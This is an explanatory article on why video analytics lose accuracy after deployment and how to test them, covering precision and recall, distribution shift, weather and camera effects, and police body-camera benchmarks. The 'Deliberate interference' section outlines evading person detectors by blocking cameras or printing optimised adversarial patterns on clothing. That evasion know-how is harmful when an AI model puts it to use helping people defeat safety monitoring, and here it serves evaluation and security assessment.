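# Checking that computer vision systems work in the field: why accuracy falls after deployment and how to evaluate video algorithms in service

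## What a video algorithm does and how its performance is measured

A video algorithm is software that analyses camera images and reports an object, event or identity, such as a person on a railway track, an abandoned bag or the number plate of a passing car. The term covers both the trained model that examines each image and the tracking and alert rules around it. Transport operators, police forces and car makers use such software, and France ran a trial of it in 2024. The main reason for using it is the volume of video. Garofolo, Contestabile and colleagues (2017) reported in *First Workshop on Video Analytics in Public Safety*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that most cities had thousands of public cameras and that people still did most of the watching.

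Developers normally test a video algorithm on recorded footage before installation, and the buyer sees the resulting score. The algorithm often does worse once installed, because rain falls, someone moves the camera, or a crowd fills a station platform. Checking a deployed system requires knowing how it processes an image and what the usual scores do and don't measure.

### From the lens to the control room

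A camera's lens, mounting height and resolution together determine how many pixels a distant person covers, and a person who covers only a few is easy to miss. Bosch's *How to benchmark Video Analytics* (2023), a technical paper from a camera manufacturer, notes that a person walking towards the camera changes the picture less than a person crossing it, so the software may detect the approaching person later. *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011), the UK Home Office's handbook to a government library of test footage, lists insects on the camera, rabbits, shadows through a fence and the camera's switch from colour to monochrome among the possible causes of false alarms.

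The camera next sets an exposure time and a gain, which is how strongly it amplifies the signal. In the dark, a long exposure collects more light and gives a less noisy picture, but it blurs a running person. A short exposure with high gain keeps the runner sharp but adds noise. In *JOCA* (2025), a study that optimises camera hardware and exposure control together for object detection, one controller lengthened the exposure when noise was strong, and another shortened it and raised the gain when motion blur did more harm.

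Sensors also differ in the range of greys they record. The camera in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) used only a narrow band of grey levels, which was absent from the network's training images. On dashcam frames degraded to that contrast, accuracy fell to 47.7% on one test set and 67.0% on another. A circuit that stretched the contrast brought both back to about 78%, but slightly reduced accuracy on images that already used the full range.

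The video is then compressed. At three bytes a pixel, a 720p camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 7 terabytes a day. *BLUE* (2026) puts the figure at roughly 2–5 gigabytes a day after compression with H.264, a common standard. H.264 discards detail, some of which a detector may need. O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, ran a detector, YOLOv5, on 50 surveillance videos at five compression levels. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, started at 0.89 and was still 0.89 when compression had cut the data rate to about a seventh, but it fell to 0.76 at the heaviest setting. Detection suffered most for bicycles, possibly because compression destroys their thin outlines, and was also poor for dark scenes and fast vehicles. Results varied widely between scenes,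 and some scenes held up even at the heaviest setting.

The network carries the compressed frames to a server, unless the algorithm runs inside the camera. A congested link can delay or lose frames, and operators may not notice, because a frozen image of an empty platform looks much like live video of one.

A detector on the server examines each frame. In modern systems it is typically a neural network that outputs a list of boxes, each with a class (such as person or vehicle) and a score for how strongly the image matches that class. It can miss a person or draw a box around a shadow. A tracker then links boxes from frame to frame, so that forty boxes become a record of one person walking left. Tracking is harder in crowds, because people pass in front of one another and the software loses them or confuses one with another. According to Bosch, many products can't separate people who stand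 close together, which makes counts and loitering times unusable in those scenes.

The alert rule turns tracks into events. In the Home Office library, a parked vehicle became an alarm event once it had stood in a no-parking zone for more than sixty seconds. Such a rule depends on the site set-up, in which someone draws the zone on the image, sets the delay and threshold, and often describes the perspective so that the software can convert pixels into metres. This description usually assumes a single flat floor, as Bosch notes, so the software misjudges anyone on the stairs. If a cleaner knocks the camera a few degrees sideways, the zone will cover the wrong piece of ground.

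In the last stage, a person looks at the alert and decides what to do. This stage also fails. Bosch describes sites where one real intruder in three months would be a lot, but the analytics can easily raise many alarms a day. Bosch reports that operators have shut such software down completely because it kept them from their other work.

Each stage works on the previous stage's output, so scoring each one separately can mislead. Singh, Delp and Reibman (2023), in *End-to-end Evaluation of Practical Video Analytics Systems for Face Detection and Recognition*, filmed 50 people inside a vehicle and ran the footage through compression, face detection, alignment and recognition in turn. The recogniser scored much better on perfectly located faces than on the detector's real output. With the camera on the console, it scored extremely well on perfectly located faces even though the detector did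 poorly.

### Training, validation and test sets

Developers fit a detector to labelled examples, which they divide into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, and the validation set to choose which network to use, how long to train it and which threshold to set. They keep the test set aside until the end, so that the score measures performance on images that played no part in either step. If they adjust the model after every look at the test score, the test set becomes another validation set and the score will be too high.

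The Home Office gave manufacturers a training set and a test set, but kept a separate evaluation set secret so that nobody could tune a system to the answers. Officials ran each submitted system on this private set. However, its footage for tracking people came from the same five camera views as the public sets. A system could therefore be fitted to those five backgrounds, score well without cheating, and still fail on footage from a different camera.

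When a test set comes from the same source as the training data, a good score is evidence about that source and may not hold for another. Two frames taken a second apart are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test measures very little. Splitting the data by day helps, but the two sets still share a lens, a mounting height and a compression setting. Performance on other sources is a practical concern, since O'Byrne and colleagues note that the vast majority of images in open datasets don't resemble surveillance footage.

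The Home Office stopped distributing its footage in November 2014, according to its web page for the *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) user guide*. The current international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), adds a "degree of difficulty" to its tests, with extreme weather, camera shake and partly hidden targets. That broadens the test, but no library contains footage from the buyer's own station. Algorithms that run inside cameras are also harder to test, because a tester may have to point the camera at a monitor to play them stored footage. Bosch warns that the screen's flicker and reflections can then lower the score.

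### Precision, recall and the alert threshold

To score an algorithm, people establish what really happened in the footage and compare it with the alerts. An alert when the event did not happen is a false alarm. An event without an alert is a miss. Two ratios follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct alerts}}{\text{correct alerts} + \text{false alarms}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct alerts}}{\text{correct alerts} + \text{misses}}$$

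Precision matters to the operator who has to answer the alerts. Recall matters to the person lying on the track.

Control rooms also count false alarms per camera per day, which they can convert directly into staff time. The count depends on scoring rules that a brochure may leave out. The Home Office, for example, logged at most one false alarm every five seconds. It also gave systems ten seconds from the start of an event to respond, so an alert in the eleventh second counted as a false alarm and the event as a miss. Wrong labels can also distort a score. In a dark colour image from Singh and colleagues' vehicle footage, annotators had marked one face where the infrared camera showed four occupants. Scoring against labels like these made the detector look better than it was.

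All of these measures depend on the alert threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also produces more false alarms. Changing the threshold may suit a particular job, but it doesn't make the algorithm better. Research papers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting mean average precision, which averages precision over the range of recall as the threshold varies, for each class of object, and then takes the mean across classes. This is useful for ranking detectors, but operators can't use it to work out how many alerts a control room will get.

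F1 does need a threshold. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and so it is low if either of them is low. The Home Office used a weighted version, with $p$ for precision, $r$ for recall and a weight $\alpha$ that favours recall as it grows:

$$F = \frac{(1+\alpha)\,p\,r}{r+\alpha p}$$

For a fenced zone that nobody should enter, it set $\alpha$ at 0.65 when an operator had to answer each alert live, and at 75 when alerts only triggered recordings for later review.

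### Rare events: the station example

The numbers in this example are invented. A railway operator runs a video algorithm on 300 cameras at a station to detect people on the tracks. The algorithm classifies video in 10-second windows, so each camera produces 8,640 windows a day and the station produces 2,592,000. Twenty intrusions happen each day, and each fills one window. The algorithm has a recall of 90% and raises 1 false alarm per 100,000 windows.

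It therefore catches 18 intrusions and misses 2. It also raises about 26 false alarms (2,592,000 / 100,000 = 25.92), so its precision is 18 / (18 + 25.92), or 41%. A single camera raises a false alarm only about once every twelve days, but the control room receives 44 alerts a day, more than half of them false.

If rain raises the false-alarm rate tenfold, false alarms rise to about 259 a day and precision falls to 18 / 277.2, or about 6.5%. Operators get an alert about every five minutes, and fourteen out of fifteen are false. The algorithm still catches 18 intrusions out of 20, so recall is unchanged, and a manager who tracked only recall would miss the problem.

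| Invented day at the station | Correct alerts | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry, 20 intrusions | 18 | 26 | 90% | 41% | 99.9989% |
| Rain, 20 intrusions | 18 | 259 | 90% | 6.5% | 99.9899% |
| Dry, 2 intrusions (daily average) | 1.8 | 26 | 90% | 6.5% | 99.9990% |
| Algorithm never alerts, 20 intrusions | 0 | 0 | 0% | none | 99.9992% |

The last column, the share of all windows that the algorithm gets right, is close to useless. The algorithm that never alerts has the best accuracy in the table, with only 20 windows wrong, whereas the working algorithm gets 28 wrong. Only one window in 129,600 contains an intrusion, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the empty windows. A claim of "99% accurate" is no more informative. An algorithm that was right 99% of the time on both intrusions and empty windows would raise about 26,000 false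 alarms a day at this station, and roughly one alert in 1,300 would be real.

The score also depends on what the alerts are for. With the Home Office weights for a fenced zone, the same output from the dry-day algorithm would score 0.52 as a live alarm and 0.89 as a trigger for recordings. A manufacturer had to show a score of at least 0.7 on the public test footage before the officials would test its system.

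Precision measured in a test is rarely the same at a real site. The Home Office's datasets each contain about 24 hours of footage, and to get enough alarm events, it had people act them out in some of that footage. Staging events is a sensible way to measure recall for rare events, but it makes them far more common than they are at a real site, which raises precision.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

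A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives definitions in which $x$ is the input, here an image, and $y$ is its label, here whether the event is taking place.

In covariate shift, the images change, so $p(x)$ differs, but the right answer for any given image, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Rain on the lens, a replacement camera and winter dusk are examples, as is the rainy day at the station. A person on the track should still be labelled as a person when seen through a wet dome, but the training set had few or no examples of this, so the model may fit such images poorly.

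In prior probability shift, the event becomes more or less common, so $p(y)$ changes, but events and non-events each look the same as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives label shift and prevalence shift as other names for it. Suppose the invented station builds a fence and intrusions drop from 20 a day to 2. Precision falls to 6.5%, as it did in the rain, although recall and the false-alarm rate have not changed. Someone who saw only the precision figure could easily blame the software. This is also the easiest shift to correct. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to adjust a model's probabilities with Bayes' theorem once the new frequency is known.

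In concept shift, the correct label for an image changes, so $p(y \mid x)$ differs. For example, if the station decides that maintenance staff in orange vests may cross the tracks at night, an image that used to count as an intrusion becomes routine. In the medical survey's example, doctors might have labelled certain cloudy patches on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 afterwards. A check on image quality can't catch this, because the images may be identical. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that the model has to be retrained, possibly on new labelled examples.

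Real changes tend to combine these. On a winter evening, images are darker and there may be fewer people near the track. Many shifts do no harm. In the tests by O'Byrne and colleagues, moderate compression altered every frame but did not change the F1 score, while the heaviest setting lowered it by 13 points out of 100. A shift is harmful if it lowers performance by more than a stated tolerance, so somebody has to choose that tolerance first.

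## Why accuracy falls outside the test environment

Accuracy can drop even when a new test closely copies the old one. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could to collect 10,000 new test photographs, known as ImageNet-V2. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on these than on the original test photographs. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of that drop to a bias in how Recht's team matched the difficulty of the new images to the old, leaving about 4 points unexplained.

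Accuracy may drop a few points even in a careful repeat of a test. Conditions on a wet platform at night differ from the test in many more ways, and the causes of failure there are worth separating because they need different fixes.

### Backgrounds and textures that go with the label

A network can learn to rely on any feature that tends to appear with the label, even one unrelated to the object, because doing so reduces its errors in training. Suppose the supplier of a station's intrusion detection algorithm staged every training intrusion with actors in yellow vests. The network could reach a low training error by responding to yellow, then miss a teenager in a grey hoodie. A test set staged the same way would not expose the problem.

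Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When ResNet-50, a standard network, identified a picture by either its shape or its texture, it chose the shape about 22% of the time, whereas people chose the shape about 96% of the time. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) links this reliance on texture, which consists of fine detail, to vision models' trouble with blurred images.

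Backgrounds matter most for fixed cameras, which record the same scenery for months. *WILDS* (2021), by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, collects ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. One consists of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The team trained a classifier on images from 243 cameras. Its F1 score averaged over species was 47 out of 100 on new images from those cameras, and 31 on images from 48 other cameras. The share of images it got right fell much less, from about 76% to 72%, because that figure depends mostly on common species and empty frames. Backgrounds can't explain the whole drop, since the mix of animals also differs from camera to camera. Whatever the cause, a buyer who tests an algorithm only on the supplier's cameras won't see this kind of drop.

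### Loss of image information

Distance is the simplest way to lose information. A person's height in the image, in pixels, is

$$h = \frac{fH}{d}$$

where $H$ is the person's real height, $d$ the distance and $f$ the focal length expressed in pixels. Take an invented station camera with frames of 1920 by 1080 pixels and $f = 1{,}150$. A person 1.7 metres tall covers 98 pixels at 20 metres and 20 pixels at 100 metres. If the detector first shrinks each frame to a width of 768 pixels, the distant person is 8 pixels tall. Many detectors in the YOLO family divide the image into cells no finer than 8 by 8 pixels, so that person fits into about one cell.

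Fog removes contrast, and it removes more of it the further away the person is. Droplets scatter light out of the path to the camera and scatter daylight into it, so that contrast falls exponentially:

$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-\beta d}$$

Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes $\beta$ about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 200 metres, the person at 20 metres keeps 74% of the contrast and the person at 100 metres keeps 22%. Fog therefore removes the most contrast from distant people, who already cover the fewest pixels.

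Video is noisier in low light. Light arrives as separate photons, and the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the number, so a quarter of the light halves the signal-to-noise ratio. A longer exposure reduces the noise but blurs anything that moves. Someone running across the view at 5 metres a second, 20 metres from the station camera, moves about 10 pixels in a thirtieth of a second, roughly a third of the width of their body. Heavy compression then removes more detail, as in the tests by O'Byrne and colleagues.

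*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test of how well classifiers handle damaged images. The test applies 15 kinds of artificial damage, including blur, noise, fog and compression, to the ImageNet test photographs at five levels of severity. ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of the clean photographs correctly and averages about 39% on the damaged ones.

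Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five current detectors on 12,424 dashcam images from clear days (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*). They then tested the detectors on clear days and, without any adaptation, on a second dataset of real images of fog, rain, snow and night. Their score, mAP50, is mean average precision, counting a box as correct if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least half of the two boxes' combined area. The last column of the table gives the average score in bad conditions as a share of the clear score.

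| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n (small) | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 73% |
| YOLOv8m (medium) | 0.670 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 75% |
| YOLO11m (medium) | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 75% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 80% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 69% |

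Accuracy fell by far the most at night, but the overall night score should be read with caution because it weights four classes equally and the night set had only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Each detector lost 73–91% of its score on those trucks, which pulled the average down. The losses were 22–34% for cars and 35–49% for people. The figures for people matter most for a railway. YOLO11m's precision on people hardly changed, from 75% on clear days to 74% at night, but its recall fell from 55% to 36%. It missed more people without raising more false alarms, so a control room would have had no sign of the problem.

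Mahin and colleagues found that every detector scored at least as well on buses in fog as on clear days, which fog can't have caused. They recorded any improvement as a loss of zero. The training images came mainly from American streets and the bad-weather images mainly from Swiss ones, with different cameras. Easier scenes in the second dataset may have hidden the effect of fog, but without a clear-day test on that dataset, nobody can tell how much of each loss came from the weather. Real test sets of bad weather are also small. One that researchers use for fog has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026).

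Vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words, fail in a different pattern. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models on 133 kinds and levels of image damage. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.6 percentage points on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels in a way a person might barely notice, lowered it by 8.1 points. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling the image and from bending it. Resampling matters in deployment because most video systems resize frames before they reach the model, and an engineer who checks the picture by eye may see nothing wrong.

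Findings on the effect of compression differ. Saxena and colleagues found that their models often performed well despite it, whereas Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, found that JPEG compression and motion blur sharply lowered performance. The choice of task may partly explain the difference, because Velayuthan and Tavakkoli included caption writing, and a model can still pick the right answer from four options when the image has lost the detail needed for a full caption.

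Multiple-choice tests can also understate the effect of image damage, because models can get some questions right without the image. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 88% of the MMBench questions correctly with the image and about 40% without it. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly criticizes broad benchmarks for including many questions whose answers barely change when the image gets worse. It also discusses cases in which mild damage raised accuracy.

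### The camera as an unintentional adversary

Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, studied a failure that needs neither rain nor darkness. They had noticed that detectors' counts of cars and people jumped from frame to frame in videos where almost nothing moved. To find out why, they built a static scene of model cars and people, pointed network cameras at it and ran the detector YOLOv5 on the frames. The true count never changed. They measured the fluctuation as the change in the number of correctly detected objects, $tp$, from one frame to the next, divided by the true number, $gt$:

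$$F_2(i) = \frac{|tp(i) - tp(i+1)|}{\text{mean}\big(gt(i),\, gt(i+1)\big)}$$

They then removed possible causes one at a time.

| Static scene, YOLOv5 | Largest swing between two frames |
| --- | --- |
| Compressed video, fluorescent light | 17.4% |
| Uncompressed frames, fluorescent light | 13.0% |
| Uncompressed frames, flicker-free light | 8.7% |

Compression and lamp flicker both contributed, but a swing of 8.7% remained after the team removed them. These percentages are consistent with a scene of 23 objects, which would mean the largest swing fell from four objects to three and then to two. Two cameras from different makers, filming the same scene without compression or flicker, gave swings of 13.1% and 4.4%.

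Paul and colleagues suspected the camera's automatic settings. A video camera keeps adjusting its exposure time and gain to produce a picture that looks smooth to people, and the user can usually set only a maximum. The largest swing was 13.0% with the maximum exposure set to a quarter of a second, and 8.7% with it set to 1/120 of a second. They concluded that the camera acts as an "unintentional adversary", because its small adjustments change pixel values in ways that people don't notice but that affect detectors.

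They describe this test as a partial validation, which seems right. They could change the maximum exposure but could not see which exposure the camera chose for each frame. Cutting the maximum thirtyfold may also change the brightness, blur and noise of every frame, and random sensor noise makes successive frames differ even at fixed settings. The experiment is strong evidence that frames that look identical can produce different detections and that exposure settings affect how often this happens, but it is weaker evidence that automatic adjustment is the root cause.

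Flickering detections disrupt tracking and the alerts that depend on it. The simple tracker in the study ended a track whenever the detector lost the object and started a new one when it came back. On a street video with 29 real tracks, it reported 157. An alert rule that requires a vehicle to stand in a zone for sixty seconds would restart its clock at each break. The team then retrained the last part of the detector on 34,000 frames from working cameras, which took less than an hour and a half. With the retrained detector, the tracker reported 94 tracks, 40% fewer but still more than three times the true number. The retraining frames also covered different sites, weather and times of day, so we can't tell from this gain how much of the original problem the camera caused.

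### New viewpoints, unfamiliar objects and crowds

A detector learns what objects look like from the angles in its training images. A ceiling camera shows the tops of heads and shoulders, which few photographs on the web show. *VLM-RobustBench* found that turning the image upside down reduced accuracy on MMBench more than 39 of the 42 graded types of image corruption did at their highest severity, even though it destroys no information.

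In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested a system that British police forces use to identify seized knives. It takes a photograph of a knife and ranks the entries in a catalogue of 543 types. They tested it on 443 photographs with moderate changes of angle, light and clutter, and on 150 harder ones in which the knife was upside down, seen from an unusual angle, heavily covered or badly lit. Each search also included about 125,000 unrelated images. With the same catalogue and software, mean average precision was 85.7% on the moderate photographs and 63.4% on the hard ones. The hard photographs mix these conditions, so the effects of angle, covering and light can't be separated.

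Unfamiliar versions of a known object cause a similar loss. In the study by Mahin and colleagues, scores for buses fell by 45–68% in rain and snow, while scores for cars fell by at most 15%. This may be because the training images contained about 140,000 cars and only 2,700 buses. Swiss and American buses may also differ more than Swiss and American cars do. Mahin and colleagues instead attribute the stability of cars to their size and distinctive structure, which seems less likely because buses are larger. Results are worse still for objects outside the detector's list of classes, since the software can only ignore them or report them as something else.

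Crowds defeat many detectors for a reason that lies partly outside the network. A detector often draws several boxes around one person, so a clean-up step compares overlapping boxes and deletes all but the highest-scoring one. If two people stand side by side, with boxes of equal size and width $w$ whose centres are a distance $s$ apart, the overlap is

$$\frac{w-s}{w+s}$$

When two detection boxes overlap too much, the software treats them as duplicates and deletes one, even if they mark two different people. If the limit is an overlap of 0.5, measured as intersection over union, the software deletes one of two equal-sized, side-by-side boxes whenever their centers are less than a third of a box width apart. Raising the limit keeps more real people but also more duplicate boxes. Testing only on people walking alone doesn't expose this problem, and the same setting can work all morning and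 undercount at rush hour. People in a crowd also hide one another's legs and torsos, so the network has less visual information for detecting each person.

### Police body cameras

Footage from police body cameras combines most of these problems. The camera swings as the officer runs, the light changes from street to hallway, and the relevant people may be half out of the frame. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from publicly available recordings of this kind, with police and civilian actions labelled second by second. The two tasks are classifying the action and answering multiple-choice questions.

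The research used 185 hours of body-camera footage from police departments in Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia, according to Princeton Engineering's account, *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026). Thirty-three students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The researchers then tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5VL. On one-minute clips, the most accurate models were right about 77% of the time and the least accurate 11%.

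The university reports that the models fail on basic details in one case out of four, but only the best models in the test did that well. An average also hides rare events, which is why accuracy was useless at the invented station. Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues single out "Weapon Out" as an action that even Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to identify, and a reviewer searching thousands of hours of video would care more about that action than about running.

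Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, attributes the models' poor results to training on video that is staged, well lit and clear. This is plausible, but a benchmark made only of body-camera footage can't show whether the cause is the training video or the difficulty of the questions. The researchers did not test the specialised products that police departments already buy. The models named in the university's account date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones.

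Mustafa and Husain tested three models from 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a pipeline of their own on 27 British body-camera recordings totalling 118 minutes. The systems had to list events, such as a handcuffing or a roadside search, and say when each took place. The best F1 score was 63.1 out of 100. Their pipeline led on five of six measures, but 13.6% of the events it reported were not supported by the recording, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker. All four systems did worse on long recordings, noisy audio and footage from edited releases. These results can't be compared directly with those from questions about short clips, because finding and timing an event is harder than answering such a question. The British set is small and consists mostly of dramatic incidents published by news outlets, some of which the models may have seen in training. Still,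 the results give no reason to think that newer models have solved the problem. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work for the body-camera company Axon, likewise reports that current vision-language models often overlook forensic details in such video.

### Deliberate interference

Weather reduces accuracy by chance, but a person who wants to avoid detection can look for the algorithm's weak points. The crudest methods are to cover the lens, turn the camera towards a wall or shine a bright light into it. These defeat any algorithm, and if the software does not check for a blocked view, the control room receives no alerts from that camera.

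Other attacks leave the picture clear but make the detector miss people. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how the pixels affect its score for "person", repeatedly adjust a pattern to lower that score, and then print the pattern on a board or a shirt. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) did this for the YOLOv2 detector in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*. When they placed a pattern of random noise over the people in test images, the detector still found about 87% of those it had found before, compared with about 26% for the optimised pattern. Covering part of the body therefore doesn't explain why the detector missed so many people with the optimised pattern.

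That measurement used patterns pasted into images, which is easier than fooling a detector with a worn pattern, because cloth folds, people turn, and a pattern on a shirt may cover only a few pixels at a distance. A pattern made for one detector may also have little effect on another. Even with these obstacles, ordinary robustness scores are not a guide to security. They average over random damage, such as the effects of weather, so they put no limit on the loss when an attacker has searched for a pattern that works.

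### Do larger models close the gap?

Vendors and some researchers reply to results like these that the models were small or old, and that the next one will handle the new conditions. Good evidence supports them. When Recht and colleagues compared many classifiers on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the ranking barely changed, and each percentage point gained on ImageNet came with a gain of slightly more than a point on ImageNet-V2. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similarly tight relationships across many other datasets and types of model. A buyer who knows nothing else about two detectors should expect the one with the higher standard test score to do better in the field.

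A model that scores higher in both clear and bad conditions does not necessarily have a smaller gap between them. In the bad-weather study, the medium version of YOLOv8 beat the small version by 0.068 on clear days and by 0.064 on average in bad conditions, so the gap was 0.165 for the small model and 0.169 for the medium one. At night the medium model scored about 0.32, barely half the small model's clear-day score. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-day score, 80%, but YOLO11m still scored higher in bad conditions, so a buyer who chose by the share kept would have picked the worse detector. DETR's poor result is probably weak evidence about its design, because Mahin and colleagues trained all five models at the same learning rate, which is ten times the default that DETR's developers published.

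The link between size and robustness is weaker for vision-language models. The table below shows each model's score on undamaged images minus its largest loss, for two model families from *VLM-RobustBench*. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. MMMU-Pro is a set of harder questions that require more reasoning.

| Model | MMBench, undamaged | MMBench, worst damage | MMMU-Pro, undamaged | MMMU-Pro, worst damage |
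| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 62.1% | 31.5% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 60.0% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 61.3% | 40.7% | 26.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 55.8% | 37.3% | 26.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 57.4% | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 57.2% | 42.0% | 32.4% |

In the Qwen family, the largest model leads the smallest by 9 points on MMMU-Pro but by only 2 under the worst damage, and its small lead on MMBench disappears. The largest InternVL model keeps its lead on MMMU-Pro. With 869 questions in one test and 532 in the other, differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The 30B Qwen model also uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is a poor test of size. Saxena and colleagues conclude that robustness is not a function of parameter count, which fits these figures, but they didn't test the much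 larger commercial models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* summarises another benchmark, in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated across 14 kinds of damage.

A model's training data seems to matter more than its size. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a model called CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. It scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as ResNet-101, an older network trained on ImageNet itself. But on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, traced the advantage mainly to the variety of the training images. This finding is the strongest support for the vendors' argument, since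 large new models usually train on more varied data too. It also means that a model's robustness depends on whether its training data included images like those from the buyer's cameras. Few vendors can document this, and it can't be inferred from a parameter count.

Larger models also need more computing power, which matters for 300 cameras running all day. Paul and colleagues found that heavier detectors gave steadier counts on street video but needed much more computing power. Some of the loss happens before the image reaches any model. At 100 metres in the fog described earlier, the person on the track is 8 pixels tall with 22% of the normal contrast. A closer camera or a longer lens would help detect that person more than a larger network would.

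## Stating what the system must do and assessing the impact of its errors

"Detect people on the tracks" states a purpose that no test result could contradict. A testable performance claim specifies the event, the operating conditions, the lowest acceptable recall, the highest acceptable number of false alarms and the response time. An impact assessment then estimates whom the remaining errors will affect, how often and how badly. For example, a station's algorithm may miss a person on the track at 100 metres in fog, which matters a great deal unless a nearer camera covers the same stretch. The operator should write both the claim and the assessment before seeing the supplier's score, because it is easy to lower a requirement afterwards.

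### Turning a purpose into a testable claim

The claim must define the event. In the French trial, the software could look for eight kinds of event listed by the data protection authority CNIL, including an abandoned object, a person on the ground after a fall and "too high a density of people". A supplier can work from such a list, but a tester also needs to know how many people per square metre is too many and how long a bag must stand alone before it counts as abandoned. Testers who set these thresholds differently will get different recall from the same footage.

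The invented station could define an intrusion as any part of a person's body below the platform edge. An alert about someone leaning out over the edge would then be a false alarm. Track workers need a separate rule, since video doesn't show who has a work permit. The station might tell testers to exclude permitted workers from the score.

The operating conditions are the written list of places, cameras, light, weather and uses for which the supplier claims the system works. If a model has no training data from below-freezing weather, a buyer in a cold country has no evidence of whether it is accurate there until someone tests it there. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, states that such a model will not be accurate in below-freezing weather, which is too strong because many distribution shifts do no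 harm. The chapter also mentions dirt on sensors and updates to sensor software as causes of shift, so the list should include a cleaning schedule and the camera's software version.

A supplier can make almost any claim true by narrowing the operating conditions. Suppose it rains at the invented station one day in four and the supplier excludes rain. A promised recall of 90% then applies to an average of only 15 of the 20 daily intrusions, so the contract guarantees that the system will detect 13.5 of them, or 67.5% of the total. The claim should state how much of the year the conditions cover and what staff will do the rest of the time, such as adding patrols.

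Limits on errors should come from what the station can tolerate. If the operator will accept at most 3 missed intrusions a day out of 20, recall must be at least 85%. For false alarms, staff time sets the limit:

$$F_{\max} = \frac{T}{t} - rE$$

Here $T$ is the staff time available each day, $t$ the time per alert, $r$ the recall and $E$ the number of real events. If the control room can spare 3 hours a day and an alert takes 2 minutes, staff can answer 90 alerts. Eighteen of those are real intrusions, which leaves room for 72 false alarms a day, or 1 per 36,000 windows. The algorithm raises 26 false alarms on a dry day and 259 in rain, so it stays within the limit in dry weather but far exceeds it in rain. A minimum precision would be a poor substitute for this limit because precision also depends on how common intrusions are.

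A response time needs a defined start and end. The Home Office's limit of ten seconds would turn all 18 of the algorithm's correct alerts into misses, because the software can't finish classifying a ten-second window until the window ends. A limit of 15 seconds from the start of the intrusion to the alert on the screen would leave five seconds for processing and transmission. The operator's work adds to the response time. A train at 80 kilometres an hour covers 2.7 kilometres in two minutes, so an operator who spends the full two minutes on an alert before calling the driver will be too late for many trains. The station may need a rule that the operator looks at the image and calls the driver within seconds, then completes the record.

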